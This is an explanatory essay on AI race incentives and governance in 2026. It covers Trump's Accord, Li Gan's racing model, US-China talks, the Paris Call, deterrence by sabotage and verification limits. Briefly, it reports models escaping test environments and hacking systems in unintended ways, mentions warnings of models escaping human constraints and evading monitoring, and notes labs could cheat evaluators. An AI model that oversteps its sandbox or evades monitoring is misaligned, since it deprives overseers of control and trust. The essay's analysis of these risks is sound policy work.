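President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, together with the leaders of Nvidia, xAI, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general, and he ordered federal agencies to use the term the same day. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that each company should have.

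1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including the risks of cyberattacks and of biological and chemical weapons. They should also stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

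The passage about hacking followed a series of incidents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments.

None of the four layers is a release gate. The companies promise to look for dangers and deal with them, but the Accord names no level of danger at which a company must hold a model back. It also sets no penalties and lets the companies keep the audit results private. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". According to the text, "it may make sense" to turn the steps into law one day. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as mission accomplished.

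The outside auditor may be the Accord's main addition for OpenAI, which already had capability thresholds, monitoring and a board committee. The Accord could matter more at a company with weaker controls. But all six signatories are American, so it does not cover the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai.

### Why companies would keep racing under the Accord

In November the economist Li Gan used a model of the AI race to analyze the Accord and concluded that it wouldn't slow anyone down. The model covers the period from when AI can do a machine learning engineer's job to when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

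Three companies divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. The danger of a catastrophe rises with a model's capability and with the speed of progress, and it falls as safety knowledge accumulates. A catastrophe at any company ruins all three. If no catastrophe happens, one company wins a commercial prize, and a company that finishes earlier is more likely to win it.

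Several key figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and others are Gan's assumptions. At full speed, each company spends half its computing power on capability research and 5% on safety, finishes in 18 months and faces a 75% chance of catastrophe. Computing power doubles every six months, so a company that slows down has more computing power when it reaches each later stage. Halving the share for capability research therefore delays the finish by only about four months, to about 22 months.

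Gan expresses the danger as a cumulative hazard *H*, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e<sup>−*H*</sup>. A 75% chance means *H* is about 1.39. The "value of a month", *V*, is how much *H* falls if every company takes a month longer. At full speed *V* is about 0.083, so an extra month would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. The industry as a whole should accept that delay, because it would lose only *r*, the monthly discount rate, which Gan sets at 0.0025.

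A company that decides for itself makes a different calculation. If there are *N* companies, its own delay removes only *V*/*N* of the hazard. It loses *r* by waiting, and it also loses some of its chance at the prize. Each company speeds up until its gains and losses balance:

*V*/*N* = *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, which gives *V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Here κ measures how much an earlier finish improves a company's odds, and π (unrelated to Tan's π) is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With three companies, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the incentive to race has these parts:

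| Part | Formula | Hazard reduction needed to justify a month's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting: profits are worth more if they come sooner | *r* | 0.25% |
| Shared hazard: a company counts only a third of the danger it adds | (*N* − 1)*r* | 0.50% |
| Contest: a head start takes the prize from rivals | κ(*N* − 1)π | 7.5% |
| Total for a racing company | *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π | 8.3% |

An industry under a common rule would wait another month for a hazard reduction of 0.25%. A racing company wants 33 times as much.

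The contest seems to dominate partly because of how Gan set up the calculation. Gan assumed that the companies spend 50% on capability research, found that discounting and shared hazard couldn't explain that much spending, and chose κ to account for the rest. With that κ, a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. This is believable for a market in which customers can switch to a later model, but nobody has measured it.

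| Situation | Share of computing power for capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Three companies, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

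The common rule almost stops capability research for years while safety research continues. If only one company follows it and cuts the share of its research that goes to capabilities to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This drop is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

Removing the prize for speed closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if this is done first. If each company first had to count all the danger it adds, the risk would fall to 33%, and removing the prize afterwards would close only 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. That average drops to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, so people who think the danger is smaller have less reason to blame the contest.

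The Accord lets each company choose its own speed, so in the model each still has the same reason to race. Audits could still make the companies put more effort into safety. If all three spent 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. It would fall to 4% if a common rule on speed also kept them from responding to the extra safety by racing faster. If audits instead made safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel 26 to 34% of the benefit.

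In Gan's model, publishing would also end the race. If every company shared its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan admits that real publications come late, leave things out and reach foreign rivals. Moonshot and Z.ai publish finished weights, but a competitor can learn much less from these than from a full account of the research.

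In Gan's model, no value of κ can account for companies spending half their computing power on capability research if the whole period is shorter than about 13 months or the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. The companies also set that share once for the entire period, so they can't slow down in response to a rival slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's models they can, if they learn soon enough what the rival is doing. The Accord's outside auditors and regular meetings might help companies learn this in time if they told each other the results, though such meetings may also raise antitrust concerns. Gan suggests that the law should distinguish rules on the pace of research from agreements on prices.

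Gan leaves out foreign developers. The common rule would delay American companies by 51 months, and even the milder version would delay them by 12. The longest estimate of open-weight models' lag is 10 months, so Chinese developers would overtake the Americans before either delay ended unless they slowed too.

### The case that one country cannot slow alone

This gives a government a serious reason to refuse a common rule at home, even if it accepts that AI is dangerous. McGuire estimated that China was 6 to 8 months behind. If American companies slowed down for longer than that, a Chinese company would build the next dangerous model first, and Americans would have no say in its precautions. American defenders would also face the danger with weaker models. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a rule that binds only the leader could then make a disaster more likely.

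Who wins the race also matters for reasons other than safety. People who share Amodei's fear of an authoritarian government having superior AI could reasonably accept a somewhat higher risk of an accident to prevent that.

But the argument rules out only a slowdown that lasts longer than the lead. A country that is seven months ahead could spend three of them on safety and still be ahead. Followers would probably slow down a little too, because they learn from the leader's published methods and its models' answers, so the leader may have even more time. If China is the only obstacle, the natural response is to propose that both countries slow down together.

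Trump also rejected cooperating with China on AI. Three days before the Accord, he said that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and compared warnings about AI to climate change, which he has called a hoax. Cooperation made no sense to him because America was ahead. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). On the day of the signing, he said that governing AI with Xi Jinping would hurt American companies, KSL reported in *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

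Trump has a point if cooperation means sharing technology, since the leader has more to give away, but a shared limit needn't involve sharing technology. A large lead also makes it easier to slow down for a while, so "we're leading China by a lot" is a poor reason to rule out doing so. Someone who thought the lead was very small would have more reason to fear slowing down.

### Critics who blame talk of a race

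Some researchers think that talking about an AI race helps create one. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge distinguished the dangers of a race from the dangers of describing AI development as one. Politicians who keep saying that their country must win make other countries feel threatened and make caution look like weakness. Other governments may then start racing too.

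Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). By then, American companies and politicians were often citing China as a reason not to regulate AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence that the Chinese government was racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The government seemed more interested in using AI throughout the economy.

Fudenberg and Koh's model makes this criticism precise. In its middle range of danger, firms race only if they expect their rivals to, so a speech that convinces both sides that a race is inevitable could start one. If the danger is low, talk makes no difference.

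The critics' case is weaker for companies than for governments. Moonshot compared Kimi K3 with Claude Fable 5 in its launch announcement, so the companies are clearly competing. But this doesn't show that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first, and in 2026 there were signs that it was worried about the technology. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

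*White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) noted in September that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with Xi's position. American sceptics can answer that a country that is behind would want its rival to slow down whether or not it feared AI. Publishing an essay also requires no sacrifice. China could show it is serious by testing models for hacking ability before developers publish the weights. Its registration system doesn't require such tests, which would burden its own companies and wouldn't depend on American consent.

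### The Shenzhen summit and the Paris Call

PBS News reported in *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) that each country saw the other as the problem. On November 19, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for their third summit of the year and agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). They also discussed superintelligence but did not define it.

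On the same day, Trump said that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day, Trump said that he and Xi wanted to work together on safety rules (News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety rules*, 2026). Trump's statements are compatible if he opposes worldwide regulation but would accept a limited deal between the two governments. That is still a big change from September, when he rejected any cooperation with China.

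"Minimum guardrails" could mean anything from an emergency phone line to a limit on training. An emergency line would help after an accident but wouldn't slow anyone down. The United States had also tightened its controls on AI chips three days before the summit. A government can restrict chips and also propose a joint slowdown, but Chinese officials who think the controls are meant to hold their country back may suspect the same of the proposal.

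Ten days before the summit, a different group, made up of six countries and ten companies, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The Call has no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The governments of the United States and China, where most frontier models come from, didn't sign, and neither did Google or Meta. Shared warnings could help the signatories respond to an attack, but a company could keep all its promises under the Call without ever delaying a model.

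### Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

Countries might also restrain each other without an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a country close to building superintelligence would threaten every other country's security, so its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start by spying, then disrupt training with secret cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. If every government expects this, none has much reason to race for dominance. The paper calls this deterrence "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It recommends that governments make the steps of escalation clear in advance and build large data centres far from cities.

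The main objection is that nobody can say when to strike. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a country may approach superintelligence through hundreds of small improvements inside a company. A rival that waits for certainty may act too late, but if it acts on a guess, it may start a war over an ordinary training run. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, also questioned the nuclear comparison.

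DeepSeek needed only 512 chips for the reinforcement learning that let R1 match o1, which strengthens the objection. A spy agency looking for huge data centres could easily miss a step like this, and sabotage can't destroy an idea once several people know it. Supporters could reply that governments don't need to know exactly where the line is, because uncertainty about a rival's reaction may make them careful. But that uncertainty can also lead a frightened government to strike early.

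A release gate wouldn't calm such a rival, because the rival most fears a powerful model that the leader keeps for itself, and a gate wouldn't stop the leader from having one.

### What verification would need

Any agreement to slow down must limit something that each side can measure at the other's companies. The measurement must also be quick, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that cheats keeps whatever lead it builds before anyone notices.

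Training compute seems the easiest quantity to limit because it requires chips that inspectors can count. If each chip ran as fast as DeepSeek's did when it trained V3, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would need about 39,000 H800 chips for 90 days, and a cluster that large is hard to hide. But if efficiency improved sixfold each year, the same capability would take about 6,500 chips after one year and about 1,100 after two, so inspectors would have to find ever smaller clusters to enforce the same limit.

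A limit on compute also misses algorithmic progress, which Kaplan considers the main source of recent gains. The clusters needed for training may already be smaller than people assumed, since most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that this figure includes reinforcement learning and calls it bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. One such proposal would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster big enough to use them. A commenter replied that the strongest models, such as Mythos, may have used more, since the figure covers only "most" models.

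Kaplan's post mainly replied to the proposal by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to base limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). This measure reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, and researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be. Kaplan, whose stated aim is to avoid AI improving itself without human oversight, sees three drawbacks, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises.

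The first is that loss doesn't reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Figures for OpenAI's models show how much this matters:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on a general capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best of these models, so it would be the first to reach a limit on loss, but o3 is much more capable. Scores on the index rise from 130 to 140 across Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, even though their loss is almost the same.

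Second, a company can change its loss by adjusting its training or the format of the test. Each company also measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast companies' losses fall but not the losses themselves. Third, a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous.

Kaplan would combine several measures, including a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer than compute to what people worry about, but a company can't use them before training to determine whether a model will cross the limit. A company could also cheat by giving the testers a weaker version. Anthropic plans to share its data with OpenAI and others.

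Another possibility is to check how companies use their chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company record every computing job, with its chip-hours and purpose, and publish the totals. In the paper's example, a company that slows down cuts capability research from 66% of its computing power to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers. Such a rule would cost companies less revenue than switching off the chips and would limit the same quantity as Gan's common rule.

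Dean and Larsen admit that the basic method isn't reliable enough, because companies would have strong incentives to mislabel capability research. They think extra checks could keep the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, inspectors could confirm a fall from 66% to 20%, but they couldn't enforce Gan's ideal share of 0.06%. Even under Gan's milder rule, which allows 7.7%, a company could do nearly twice the permitted research without detection.

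Outside evaluators would make such cheating harder. Anthropic wrote in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it planned to admit evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would monitor how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. If its American rivals did the same, the companies could check each other's restraint without a new law.

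China would be much harder to include. Even with help from intelligence agencies, the White House could say only that Moonshot had "likely" used chips in Thailand to train its models. An agreement would need each country's inspectors in the other's data centres, or devices on the chips that report how companies use them, and both governments would worry about spying. They could start with something easier to check, such as a promise to test whether models can hack or help make biological weapons before anyone publishes the weights. Either side could download the published model and repeat the tests, though it would learn of a violation only after the weights were out.
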